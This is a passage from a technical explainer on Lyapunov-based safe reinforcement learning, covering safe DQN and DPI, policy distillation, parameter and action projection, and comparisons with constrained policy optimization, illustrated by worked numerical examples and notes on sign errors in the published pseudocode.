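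A more serious problem is that the critics learn only about actions that appear in the data. The cautious baseline never enters a hazard, so its episodes contain no evidence about the cost of entering one, and the network's estimate $\hat Q_D$ for that action is an extrapolation. If the estimate is too low, the update lets the policy enter hazards too often. A starting policy that enters each hazard 5% of the time would provide the evidence, but it would use 0.1 of the 0.5 budget.

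### Safe DQN and safe DPI

Safe DQN repeats the following steps.

1. Act with the current policy $\pi_k$ and store each transition in a replay buffer, a memory from which the agent can learn repeatedly.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions. Compute $\tilde\epsilon$ and $\hat Q_L$ from the critics.
3. At each next state $x'$ in the batch, find the probabilities $\pi'(\cdot|x')$ that minimise the average of $\hat Q$ subject to the Lyapunov constraint.
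4. Move each critic towards its target, which is the cost just observed plus an estimate of what follows.
5. Train the policy network to reproduce $\pi'$. The result is $\pi_{k+1}$.

The targets for the constraint and length critics are

$$y_D=d(x)+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,\hat Q_D(x',a'),\qquad y_T=1+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,\hat Q_T(x',a'),$$

with the sums equal to zero if $x'$ is terminal. Both use $\pi_k$ because $L$ has to describe the baseline. The stored transitions may come from older policies, since only the averaging over the next action depends on the policy.

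The two algorithms differ in the target for the objective critic:

$$y_{\text{DQN}}=c(x,a)+\sum_{a'}\pi'(a'|x')\,\hat Q(x',a'),\qquad y_{\text{DPI}}=c(x,a)+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,\hat Q(x',a').$$

Safe DQN computes its target as if the agent already followed the improved policy at the next state. Ordinary DQN does the same, but takes the lowest-cost next action without any constraint. Safe DPI estimates the cost of the current policy before improving it. Suppose the agent goes around $h_1$ under the cautious baseline. The safe DPI target is $4+7=11$, the true cost of continuing with that baseline. The safe DQN target is $4+0.8\times7+0.2\times1=9.8$, because the improved policy would enter $h_2$ a fifth of the time.

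The published pseudocode for safe DQN has a sign error in its gradient step. It subtracts a multiple of $(y-\hat Q)\nabla\hat Q$ from the weights, which moves the estimate away from its target. The step should add that term. The pseudocode for safe DPI avoids the problem by defining the weights as those that minimise the squared error.

### Solving the problem at one state

With four moves, the problem in step 3 is a tiny linear programme. For larger action sets, Chow and colleagues add an entropy term with a weight $\tau>0$, which gives a solution in closed form. At a fixed state, the agent then minimises

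$$\sum_a\pi(a)\big[Q(a)+\tau\log\pi(a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_L(a)\le b,\qquad b=\sum_a\pi_B(a)\,Q_L(a)+\tilde\epsilon.$$

Here $b$ is the baseline's average requirement plus the permitted increase. Attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint. For a fixed $\lambda$, setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero, with a further constant to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

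$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\,Q_L(a)}{\tau}\right).$$

Substituting this back leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, which the agent has to maximise:

$$g(\lambda)=-\tau\log\sum_a\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(a)+\lambda Q_L(a)}{\tau}\right)-\lambda b.$$

Its derivative is the average of $Q_L$ under $\pi_\lambda$, minus $b$. If $\lambda=0$ already satisfies the constraint, that is the answer. Otherwise the derivative must be zero:

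$$\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a)\,Q_L(a)-\sum_a\pi_B(a)\,Q_L(a)-\tilde\epsilon=0.$$

The appendix of the 2018 paper prints this condition with plus signs before the baseline's average and $\tilde\epsilon$. These signs must be wrong, because none of the three quantities is negative when the baseline is feasible, so their sum is zero only if each of them is zero. The polynomial equation derived from the condition in the appendix has the same error. Satija and colleagues follow the same derivation for their own constraint and subtract the average requirement from the remaining budget, which is consistent with the correction.

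At $s_2$ with $\tau=1$, the objective values are 7 for going around and 1 for going through, and $b=0.25+0.25=0.5$. With $\lambda=0$, the agent would go through 99.8% of the time. The corrected condition gives $\lambda\approx5.91$, which lowers this probability to 0.2, the permitted amount. The left-hand side of the printed condition is at least 0.75 for every $\lambda$, so the condition has no solution.

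Binary search can find $\lambda$ because raising $\lambda$ always lowers the average of $Q_L$ unless all actions have the same $Q_L$. The search fails when $\tilde\epsilon=0$ and the baseline takes only the actions with the lowest $Q_L$. Any other actions must then have a probability of exactly zero to satisfy the constraint, but the exponential formula gives every action a positive probability.

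The entropy term also has a drawback. It rewards randomness, so the agent would enter $h_1$ as often as the constraint allowed even if going through it saved nothing, using up budget that could have gone to $s_2$.

### Fitting one network to many solutions

An agent with thousands of states, or with images as observations, cannot store separate probabilities for each one. Chow and colleagues therefore use policy distillation, which trains one network $\pi_\phi$ to imitate the solutions $\pi'$ on a batch of states. The training minimises

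$$\sum_{x\text{ in batch}}D_{\text{JSD}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JSD}}$ is zero if two distributions are equal and at most $\log2\approx0.69$.

Every target $\pi'$ satisfies its Lyapunov constraint, but the fitted network may not, because the loss measures only distance from the target, not whether the constraint holds. At the junctions, the target probability is 0.2. If the network outputs 0.26 at both, the expected constraint cost is 0.52, over the limit of 0.5, yet the divergence at each junction is only about 0.0025. An equally large error on the safe side, to 0.14, has a divergence of about 0.0032, so the loss is slightly lower for the unsafe error.

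The network also shares its weights across states, so training can make it less accurate in a rare state to fit common ones better, even if the rare state is next to a hazard. And it chooses actions in states that were in no batch, where nothing has checked its output against the constraint. A designer could add a penalty to the loss for exceeding the constraint, or solve the local problem again whenever the agent acts and use the network only as a starting point. The second option removes the fitting error but still relies on the critics.

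### Mixing the old and new policies

To make learning more stable, Chow and colleagues suggest moving only part of the way towards the solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_k+\alpha\,\pi',\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

If $\hat Q_L$ is exact, this is always safe. The baseline and $\pi'$ both satisfy the Lyapunov constraint, which is linear in the action probabilities, so every mixture of them does too.

Mixing matters more when the critics are wrong. Suppose the constraint critic estimates the cost of a hazard visit at 0.375 when the true cost is 1. The constraint then permits a probability of $0.25/(0.375+0.25)=0.4$ at each junction, and the true constraint cost rises to 0.8. With $\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities rise only to 0.2 and the cost to 0.4, which is within the limit. The agent can then gather data on the hazards and correct the critic before the probabilities rise further. If the critic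 does not improve, later updates still push the cost past the limit, because an estimate of 0.375 per visit allows 1.33 visits per episode.

### The grid-world learning experiment

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on their 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, this time without giving the agent the transition probabilities. The agent observed either a one-hot code, which is a list with a 1 at the agent's position and 0 elsewhere, or an image of the whole map. The experiments with each kind of observation used thresholds of 1 and 5 obstacle hits.

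Each iteration collected one episode of 100 steps and then made 10 training steps on batches of 128 transitions. The shortest route to the goal takes between 24 and 48 moves, so 100 steps allow for detours. The target networks, older copies of the critics that keep the training targets steady, changed every 10 iterations. The baseline changed every 50 iterations, or every 5,000 environment steps and 500 training steps. The plots cover about 20,000 episodes, enough for about 400 baselines.

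The comparison included unconstrained DQN and DPI, and Lagrangian versions of both. The Lagrangian versions used a fixed multiplier that the researchers chose by an extensive grid search.

| Method | Return | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Safe DQN and safe DPI | Good, in some cases similar to the unconstrained versions | No further violations once training had found a safe policy |
| Lagrangian DQN and DPI | Often lower | More violations during training; with one-hot observations and a threshold of 5, not reliably safe |

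The Lagrangian results also depended heavily on the initial conditions, and learning the multiplier during training gave similar or worse behaviour. The grid search favours the Lagrangian method more than it appears to, because each candidate multiplier needs its own training run and an agent in the real world would incur the violations from all of them.

Chow and colleagues started training from a randomised policy to make the task harder. The feasibility theorem requires a feasible initial policy, so it did not apply. The initial policy probably exceeded the constraint threshold by a wide margin. At the paper's usual obstacle density of 0.3, an agent that wandered at random for 100 steps would spend roughly 30 of them on obstacles, and the threshold was 1 or 5.

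The pseudocode requires a feasible initial policy and has no step for handling a negative slack estimate. Applied literally, the formula makes $\tilde\epsilon$ negative, so the Lyapunov constraint requires a reduction in constraint cost at every state. Suppose the agent at the junctions begins by entering each hazard half the time. Its constraint cost is 1, its slack is −0.5, and $\tilde\epsilon=-0.5/3=-1/6$. Repeatedly solving the problem at the two junctions lowers the probabilities to 0.3, 0.26 and then 0.252, and the constraint cost to 0.6, 0.52 and then 0.504. The cost approaches the limit of 0.5 but never falls below it. The agent has only one action at the hazards, so it cannot make the required reduction there, and the safety proof fails. For some initial policies, the problem has no solution at a junction either. For example, if the agent always goes around $h_1$ and always through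 $h_2$, no probability at $s_1$ is low enough to satisfy the constraint.

In these experiments, once an agent had a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. This agrees with the theory, but the theory does not guarantee it here, because the proof assumes exact values of $L$ and policies that satisfy every constraint, while these agents used estimated critics and a distilled network. The curves are also averages over 20 trials, so individual runs may have exceeded the threshold even where the average is below it.

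Two later studies report less favourable results for the period before the first safe policy. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, ran safe DQN on a similar grid with the same thresholds, episode length and refresh intervals. It reached a safe policy only at the end of training, both there and on a 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles, where the agent saw only part of the grid at a time. This is consistent with the 2018 observation, since an agent can take most of its training to find a safe policy and then stay safe. Jeddi and colleagues add that many complex tasks have no known feasible policy to start from.

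Satija and colleagues tested a Lyapunov-based learner on a 12-by-12 grid where the threshold allowed two visits to a pit. They also started from a random policy and applied a safeguard update whenever the agent was over the limit. Their own method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov version, with a somewhat lower return, but it too exceeded the limit early in training. They conclude that an agent without prior knowledge cannot be completely safe while acquiring it. Both groups were comparing the Lyapunov method with a competing method of their own, and Satija and colleagues paired it with a different learning algorithm, so neither result is a neutral replication. Both groups did find that a random start leads to violations.

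### Refreshing the baseline, estimating the slack and logging

A designer has to decide how often to replace the baseline. Replacing it before the critics are accurate for the new baseline can break the limit, even if the critics were perfect for the old one. For example, if the agent moves from the cautious baseline to probabilities of 0.2 and adopts the new policy as its baseline, the critics still describe the old one. Their estimates leave out the hazard visits that now follow at $s_2$, so they put the constraint cost at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The slack appears to be 0.3, the next update raises both probabilities to 0.32, and the true constraint cost becomes 0.64. With accurate critics for the new baseline, the same update would have stopped at probabilities of 0.24 and a constraint cost of 0.48.

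Waiting longer to refresh the baseline does comparatively little harm. In the exact calculation, three updates achieved more than 99% of the total reduction in objective cost, so an agent with 400 baselines has many more than it needs for that problem. Refreshing the baseline when the critics' errors have stopped falling is safer than refreshing it after a fixed number of episodes.

The slack estimate needs a second source besides the critic, because every state's constraint depends on this one number. The average constraint cost of recent episodes run with the baseline can serve as that source. This average is not affected by the critic's errors, but it is noisy. With probabilities of 0.24 at both junctions, the true slack is 0.02, while the standard error over 50 episodes is about 0.085, so the agent cannot tell whether it has any budget left. It would need about 3,600 episodes to bring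 the standard error down to 0.01. A cautious designer would take the higher of the two cost estimates, add a margin for the noise, and set $\tilde\epsilon$ to zero if no slack remains.

Discounting can also distort the estimate. Satija and colleagues trained their critics with a discount factor of 0.99 but measured the constraint cost without discounting. At that discount factor, an obstacle hit 100 steps ahead adds only 0.37 of a hit to the critic's estimate, so the estimated slack is too large.

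The training log should make these errors visible:

| Quantity to log for each baseline | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|
| Average constraint cost of real episodes, next to the critic's prediction | A critic that underestimates the cost |
| Estimated slack and $\tilde\epsilon$, with their signs | An infeasible baseline, or a budget that has run out |
| Share of states where the local problem has no solution | A policy update outside the conditions of the proof |
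| Amount by which the fitted network exceeds the Lyapunov constraint on states kept out of training | Distillation error |
| Total constraint cost before the first safe policy, for each run separately | Damage that an average over runs or a final score would hide |

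## Extending the method to policy gradients and continuous actions

Safe DQN and safe DPI need a list of actions to choose from, but a robot's motor commands are real numbers. Chow and colleagues extended the Lyapunov method to continuous actions in a paper they circulated in 2019 and published at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in 2020.

### What breaks with continuous states and actions

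When actions are continuous, the sum in the Lyapunov constraint becomes an integral:

$$\int\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a)\,da\;\le\;\tilde\epsilon(x)\quad\text{for every state }x.$$

With continuous actions, the agent has to choose a probability density instead of a few numbers. If a neural network represents $Q_L$, the integral in the Lyapunov constraint usually has no closed form. Continuous states make the problem harder because each of the infinitely many states has its own constraint.

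Chow and colleagues therefore turn to policy gradient methods. A network with parameters $\theta$ outputs an action, or the mean and spread of a distribution over actions. The algorithm estimates from samples how the expected cost changes with $\theta$, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower that cost. The task is now to minimise $C_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)$ over $\theta$ while satisfying every constraint above.

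Using the same weights $\theta$ for every state brings back some of the coupling that the Lyapunov function had removed. Each constraint involves the action probabilities at only one state, but $\theta$ sets the probabilities at all of them, so a change in $\theta$ that satisfies one constraint can break another.

Chow and colleagues propose two solutions: parameter projection, or θ-projection, which restricts the change in $\theta$, and action projection, or a-projection, which leaves $\theta$ free and corrects each action before the agent takes it. Both use discounting and the constant auxiliary cost $\tilde\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big)$. In a task that never ends, this constant adds the same amount, $\tilde\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, to $Q_L$ for every action. The gradients of $Q_L$ therefore equal those of $Q_D$, and the agent no longer needs a critic for episode length.

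### Parameter projection: the surrogate objective

To improve the policy, the agent has to predict the cost of a policy that it has not yet run. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact expression for the difference between two policies. For the objective cost it reads

$$C_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)-C_{\pi_B}(x_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu_\theta,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(x,a)-V(x)\big].$$

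Here $Q$ and $V$ are the baseline's expected costs with and without a fixed first action, and $\mu_\theta$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The agent has no data from $\mu_\theta$. It does have data from $\mu_B$, the states that the baseline visits, and the two distributions are similar if the policies are. Parameter projection therefore uses $\mu_B$ and adds a penalty for moving away from the baseline:

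$$C_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu_B,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(x,a)-V(x)\big]+\beta\,\overline D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_B).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are equal. $\overline D_{KL}$ is its average over the states that the baseline visits. If $\beta$ is large enough for the whole expression to be an upper bound on the true cost, any $\theta$ that brings the expression below $C_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ improves on the baseline.

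*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves an improvement guarantee of this kind, but its bound uses the largest KL divergence at any state, whereas Chow and colleagues use the average. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound that uses the square root of the average divergence. When the policies are close, the square root is much larger than the divergence itself (0.01 for an average divergence of 0.0001). Chow and colleagues also treat $\beta$ as a tuning parameter, so the planning guarantee that the objective cost never rises does not carry over.

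They then approximate the problem near the baseline. Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta_B$ be the change in the parameters. The expected cost becomes linear in $\Delta$, with gradient $g$. The KL divergence becomes quadratic, because it has its minimum of zero at $\Delta=0$ and so no linear term. With $H$ as its matrix of second derivatives, the update solves

$$\min_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(x)^\top\Delta\le\tilde\epsilon\;\text{ for every }x,$$

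where $b(x)$ is the gradient of the average of $Q_L$ at $x$ with respect to $\theta$. A standard identity turns this gradient into an average over the baseline's own actions,

$$b(x)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_B}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x)\,Q_D(x,a)\big]\quad\text{at }\theta=\theta_B,$$

which the agent can estimate from samples. This removes the integral, but there are still infinitely many constraints.

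### Averaging the constraints

Chow and colleagues combine the constraints by averaging them over sampled states, just as *Trust Region Policy Optimization* replaces the largest KL divergence with the average one. This leaves a single constraint, $\bar b^\top\Delta\le\tilde\epsilon$, where $\bar b$ is the average of $b(x)$. Requiring the largest violation over all states to be at most zero would be exact, but they reject this because a maximum is not differentiable everywhere and can make gradient methods unstable.

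The update then has a closed form. Attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero:

$$\Delta=-\frac1\beta H^{-1}\big(g+\lambda\bar b\big),\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{-\beta\tilde\epsilon-\bar b^\top H^{-1}g}{\bar b^\top H^{-1}\bar b}\right]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Unlike in the Lagrangian method, the agent computes this multiplier afresh from the current slack at each update.

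The pseudocode in both versions of the paper mistakenly defines $\bar b$ with the objective critic instead of the constraint critic, which makes $\bar b$ equal to $g$. The numerator of $\lambda$ is then never positive for a feasible baseline, so $\lambda$ is always zero and the constraint has no effect.

### The same constraint as CPO

Substituting $\tilde\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big)$ into the averaged constraint and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

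$$D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\bar b^\top\Delta\;\le\;d_0.$$

This is the linearised constraint in constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. They derived it without a Lyapunov function, by applying their expression for the difference between two policies to the constraint cost, replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's, and linearising the result. The left-hand side is therefore a first-order estimate of the new policy's constraint value at the start.

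CPO controls the step size with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence, which defines a trust region, whereas parameter projection uses the penalty $\beta$. After proposing a step, CPO also runs a backtracking line search, which tests the constraint on the sampled data without the linear approximation and shortens the step until the test succeeds. Chow and colleagues leave out the line search to save computation and keep the whole update differentiable. They describe CPO without its line search as a special case of parameter projection.

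Averaging merges the constraints at separate states back into one limit on the trajectory. With a constant auxiliary cost, parameter projection protects against violations no better than CPO does, and it lacks CPO's line search.

### What averaging gains and loses

Averaging does remove the stall that safe policy iteration reached at the two junctions, with a hazard probability of 0.25 at each and no slack left. The averaged constraint adds the changes together:

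$$(p_1-0.25)+(p_2-0.25)\le0.$$

The agent can now lower $p_1$ to 0 and raise $p_2$ to 0.5, which is the optimal policy.

The danger is that a surplus at one state can hide a breach at another. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, and its baseline goes left 10% of the time and right 90% of the time. Each path offers an optional hazard with a constraint cost of 1. The baseline never enters either hazard, and the threshold is 0.1. If $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the new probabilities of entering the hazards, the averaged constraint is

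$$0.1\,p_{\text{left}}+0.9\,p_{\text{right}}\le0.1.$$

The choice at the fork does not appear in the inequality, because both paths have a constraint value of zero under the baseline. A policy that always goes left and then enters the hazard therefore satisfies the inequality, even though its true constraint cost is 1, ten times the threshold. Separate constraints would have prevented this. Without discounting, the constant auxiliary cost is $0.1/2=0.05$, so the agent could enter the hazard only about 5% of the times it went left.

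The averaged constraint fails here because it weights each state by how often the baseline visits it, while the true cost depends on how often the new policy does. The error is the product of the change in visits and the change in action probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the policy step gets smaller. If the new policy goes left 11% of the time instead of the baseline's 10%, and then enters the hazard with probability 0.1, the estimated cost is 0.01 and the true cost is 0.011. Because the KL penalty keeps steps small, it contributes to safety as well as to stable learning.

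Achiam and colleagues bound the excess for CPO. In the notation used here, the new policy satisfies

$$D_{\pi}(x_0)\;\le\;d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_D}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest change in expected constraint cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step and then the baseline. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\varepsilon_D$. If $\varepsilon_D$ is only 0.1, this is an excess of 140. A discounted total cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

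*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to a stricter kind of constraint, and its bound also loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to compensate. Like CPO's bound, it does not account for errors in the estimated costs. Parameter projection has no fixed $\delta$ for such a bound, because its tuned penalty discourages large steps without ruling them out. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that adds the worst-case error to the constraint to guarantee feasibility, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

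### Action projection and the safety layer

The other approach keeps a separate check at each state and applies it when the agent acts. It builds on *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which adds a safety layer to the end of a policy network. The network proposes an action, and the layer replaces it with the nearest action that should keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, below its limit at the next step. The layer predicts this quantity with a model that is linear in the action. The model's coefficients come from a neural network trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

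Their layer predicts only one step ahead. This suits the physical systems they have in mind, where correcting an action or two can keep a temperature or a distance within its limit. A limit on total cost requires a longer horizon, because an action that is harmless now can lead to large costs later. Chow and colleagues therefore replace the predicted quantity with $Q_L$, which includes future constraint costs under the baseline policy.

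For a deterministic policy the integral disappears. Let $a_\theta$ be the network's proposal at $x$ and $a_B$ the baseline's action. The Lyapunov safety layer looks for the action $a$ closest to $a_\theta$ that satisfies

$$Q_L(x,a)-Q_L(x,a_B)\le\tilde\epsilon.$$

A neural network for $Q_L$ can make the set of permitted actions a complicated shape, so Chow and colleagues replace the left-hand side with its linear approximation around $a_B$. With $g_L=\nabla_aQ_L(x,a)$ at $a=a_B$, the layer solves

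$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-a_\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_L^\top(a-a_B)\le\tilde\epsilon.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $a-a_\theta+\lambda g_L=0$. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the corrected action lies on the boundary, and substituting it into the constraint determines $\lambda$:

$$a=a_\theta-\lambda g_L,\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{g_L^\top(a_\theta-a_B)-\tilde\epsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\right]_+.$$

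The layer checks the action in every state the agent reaches, unlike the distillation step in safe DQN and safe DPI. If the critic were exact and $Q_L$ were linear in the action, the corrected policy would satisfy every Lyapunov constraint and the full feasibility proof would apply.

### A worked case and a sign error

Take an action with two components. The constraint gradient is $(1,2)$, the baseline action is $(0,0)$, the proposal is $(1,1)$ and the auxiliary cost is 0.5. The proposal would raise the required allowance by $1\times1+2\times1=3$, six times the permitted increase. The multiplier is

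$$\lambda=\frac{3-0.5}{1^2+2^2}=0.5,$$

and the corrected action is $(1,1)-0.5\times(1,2)=(0.5,0)$. It raises the allowance by exactly 0.5.

In the 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues write the correction with a plus sign, as $a_\theta+\lambda g_L$. This would give $(1.5,2)$ and raise the allowance by 5.5, so the layer would make an unsafe proposal worse. The published version has a minus sign, matching the formula that Dalal and colleagues prove for their own layer. Implementations based on the preprint may therefore have the wrong sign.

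The published version also adds a mixing weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which pulls the action towards the baseline. The layer then minimises

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2}\|a-a_\theta\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\|a-a_B\|^2$$

under the same constraint. The solution first mixes the two actions and then corrects the mixture:

$$a=(1-\eta)a_\theta+\eta a_B-\lambda g_L,\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{(1-\eta)\,g_L^\top(a_\theta-a_B)-\tilde\epsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\right]_+.$$

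With $\eta=0.5$, the mixture is $(0.5,0.5)$, the multiplier is 0.2 and the result is $(0.3,0.1)$.

| Action | Value | Increase in allowance (linear estimate) | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $(1,1)$ | 3 | no |
| Published formula, $\eta=0$ | $(0.5,0)$ | 0.5 | yes |
| Published formula, $\eta=0.5$ | $(0.3,0.1)$ | 0.5 | yes |
| Preprint formula | $(1.5,2)$ | 5.5 | no |

Staying close to the baseline matters because the linear estimate is accurate only there. Suppose the true increase is the linear estimate plus the squared distance from the baseline action. The true increase is then 0.75 at $(0.5,0)$ and 0.6 at $(0.3,0.1)$, so both actions break the constraint, the mixed one by less. A larger $\eta$ leaves a margin. With $\eta=0.9$, the action is $(0.1,0.1)$ and the true increase is only 0.32. However, improvement is slower because the agent can move only a tenth of the way towards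 each proposal.

### Where the linear constraint fails

The approximation works worst when the baseline is most cautious. If $a_B$ minimises the future constraint cost and is not at the edge of the action range, the gradient $g_L$ is zero. The linearised constraint then becomes $0\le\tilde\epsilon$, which permits every action, and the formula for $\lambda$ divides by zero. For example, if the constraint cost of a single motor command rises as $a^2$ from a baseline of 0, an auxiliary cost of 0.5 should limit the command to about 0.71 in either direction. The safety layer would instead let a command of 2 through unchanged. Mixing with $\eta=0.5$ would reduce it to 1, which is still too large.

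Parameter projection has the same weakness, because $\bar b$ is zero when no small change in $\theta$ can lower the constraint cost. Only the KL penalty then limits the update. The policy that minimises the constraint cost is therefore a risky starting point here, although it is a safe one in planning. Neither version of the paper discusses this problem.

The closed form also assumes that the agent can take any action, whereas real motors have limits. For example, if each component must lie between −1 and 1, the constraint gradient is still $(1,2)$, the baseline action is $(-1,-1)$ and the proposal is $(1,-1)$, then the formula returns $(0.7,-1.6)$. Clipping the second component to −1 gives $(0.7,-1)$, which raises the constraint value by 1.7 when only 0.5 is allowed. A numerical solver that includes the limits would return $(-0.5,-1)$. Chow and colleagues mention that such a solver can run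 inside the network.

### Training a network whose actions get corrected

The nearest permitted action is not always the best one. With the constraint from the worked case, suppose the expected objective cost after action $(a_1,a_2)$ is $4-3a_1-a_2$ and neither component can exceed 1. The network learns to output $(1,1)$, which has a cost of 0. The layer changes this to $(0.5,0)$, which has a cost of 2.5. But $(1,-0.25)$ also satisfies the constraint and has a lower cost, 1.25.

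Whether the network finds the better action depends on whether the gradient passes through the layer. If it does, the network can learn to output $(1,-0.25)$, because the gradient then reflects the reduction in cost from moving along the boundary of the permitted set. Otherwise, the network keeps outputting $(1,1)$ and the agent keeps taking $(0.5,0)$. Chow and colleagues describe training through the layer as an advantage of action projection, but their pseudocode computes the gradient at the network's own output and lists the projection as a separate last step.

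Training through the layer creates another problem. The layer maps both $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,0)$, so the gradient contains no information about how far a proposal lies outside the permitted set. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare layers inside the policy with layers that the learning algorithm treats as part of the environment, using hard constraints at every step rather than Lyapunov constraints. Aliasing did more harm when the layer was inside the policy, where the gradient is zero in the direction of the correction. A penalty on the distance between proposed and corrected actions pushes the network's proposals back toward the permitted set. With suitable remedies, the layer inside the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments.

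The next Lyapunov function must describe the policy that the agent actually ran, including its corrections, but the pseudocode writes the baseline as $\pi_{\theta_k}$ without specifying whether this includes the layer. If it means the network alone, the baseline may be infeasible. If it includes the layer, computing $a_B$ at a new state requires the previous baseline, and so on back to the first policy. A designer could avoid this chain by training a network to imitate the corrected actions before each refresh, but that would bring back the distillation error from the discrete case.

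### The DDPG and PPO variants

Chow and colleagues combine each projection with two standard learning algorithms. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a critic on stored transitions and uses the critic's gradient to improve the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses fresh data from the current policy, and the version used here penalises the KL divergence from the previous policy. Parameter projection gives SDDPG and SPPO, and action projection gives SDDPG-a and SPPO-a.

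SPPO follows the derivation above most closely. Its step is $-H^{-1}(g+\lambda\bar b)$ scaled by a learning rate. If the rate is at most 1, the step goes no further than the exact solution and satisfies the averaged linear constraint, provided the baseline is feasible.

SDDPG computes $\lambda$ with the same formula but then takes an ordinary gradient step, without $H^{-1}$. Because $\lambda$ was derived for the step with $H^{-1}$, the ordinary step can violate even the averaged linear constraint. The pseudocode for parameter projection also ends with an action projection, although the main text presents the two methods as alternatives. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they partly compare action projection alone with both projections together.

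DDPG is attractive mainly because it can reuse data from earlier policies (off-policy data), so a robot needs less real-world training time. CPO cannot easily do this because its estimates rely on data from the current policy.

Old data describe the states and actions that old policies preferred, though, so the critics may be inaccurate where the current policy goes. Chow and colleagues call this covariate shift and say that it makes the constraint harder to satisfy. For parameter projection, averaging $b(x)$ over stored states would add another error, because the link to the trajectory limit depends on weighting states by how often the current baseline visits them. The pseudocode avoids this by using stored data only for the critics and computing the averages from new trajectories. The buffer therefore reduces the need for new data less than it would if every part of the update could use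 it.

### Several constraints at once

A robot may have separate limits on collisions and energy use, each with its own threshold and Lyapunov function. Parameter projection extends easily to multiple constraints. Achiam and colleagues show that CPO's update with $m$ constraints reduces to a convex problem in $m+1$ variables, which is small even if the network has thousands of parameters.

Dalal and colleagues keep the closed form for action projection by assuming that at most one constraint is active, that is, requires a correction. They compute a multiplier for each constraint and apply only the largest. Chow and colleagues make the same assumption in the preprint.

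The assumption can fail even when the proposal breaks only one constraint. Suppose the worked case also has a second constraint, with gradient $(1,-1)$ and an auxiliary cost of 0.05. The proposal $(1,1)$ satisfies this constraint because the increase is $1-1=0$. Correcting for the original constraint moves the action to $(0.5,0)$, which raises the increase in the second to 0.5, ten times the permitted amount. The nearest action that satisfies both is $(0.2,0.15)$, and finding it requires solving for both multipliers together. A quadratic programming solver can do this at each step. If every slack is non-negative, the baseline action satisfies all the constraints, so the linearised problem always has a solution.

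Dalal and colleagues suggest two options that require less computation. If only a few constraints can be active at once, the layer can try every combination. A designer can also merge related limits into one, for example by using the distance to the nearest wall instead of a separate distance for each wall.

### Stochastic policies

The projection formula applies to a single action, but PPO samples its actions from a distribution. The Lyapunov constraint limits the average of $Q_L$ over that distribution, so correcting every sample would be stricter than necessary. It would also complicate learning because, as Markgraf and colleagues point out, the corrected samples pile up on the boundary of the permitted set and their distribution generally has no closed form.

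For a Gaussian policy, it is simpler to correct the mean. If $Q_L$ is linear in the action, its average equals its value at the mean action. If $Q_L$ is curved, the average also depends on the spread. Suppose again that the required allowance grows with the squared distance from the baseline action. Even if the mean stays at the baseline, raising the standard deviation of both components from 0.1 to 0.5 adds $2\times(0.25-0.01)=0.48$ to the average, which is almost the whole auxiliary cost of 0.5.

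In the preprint, Chow and colleagues accordingly call for projecting both the mean and the standard deviation. In the published version, they say they kept the variance fixed in their experiments, and they leave policies with a learned variance to future work. The published appendix still describes a network that outputs the logarithm of the variance, as the preprint did, so the exact set-up is unclear.

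### Approximations and the proof

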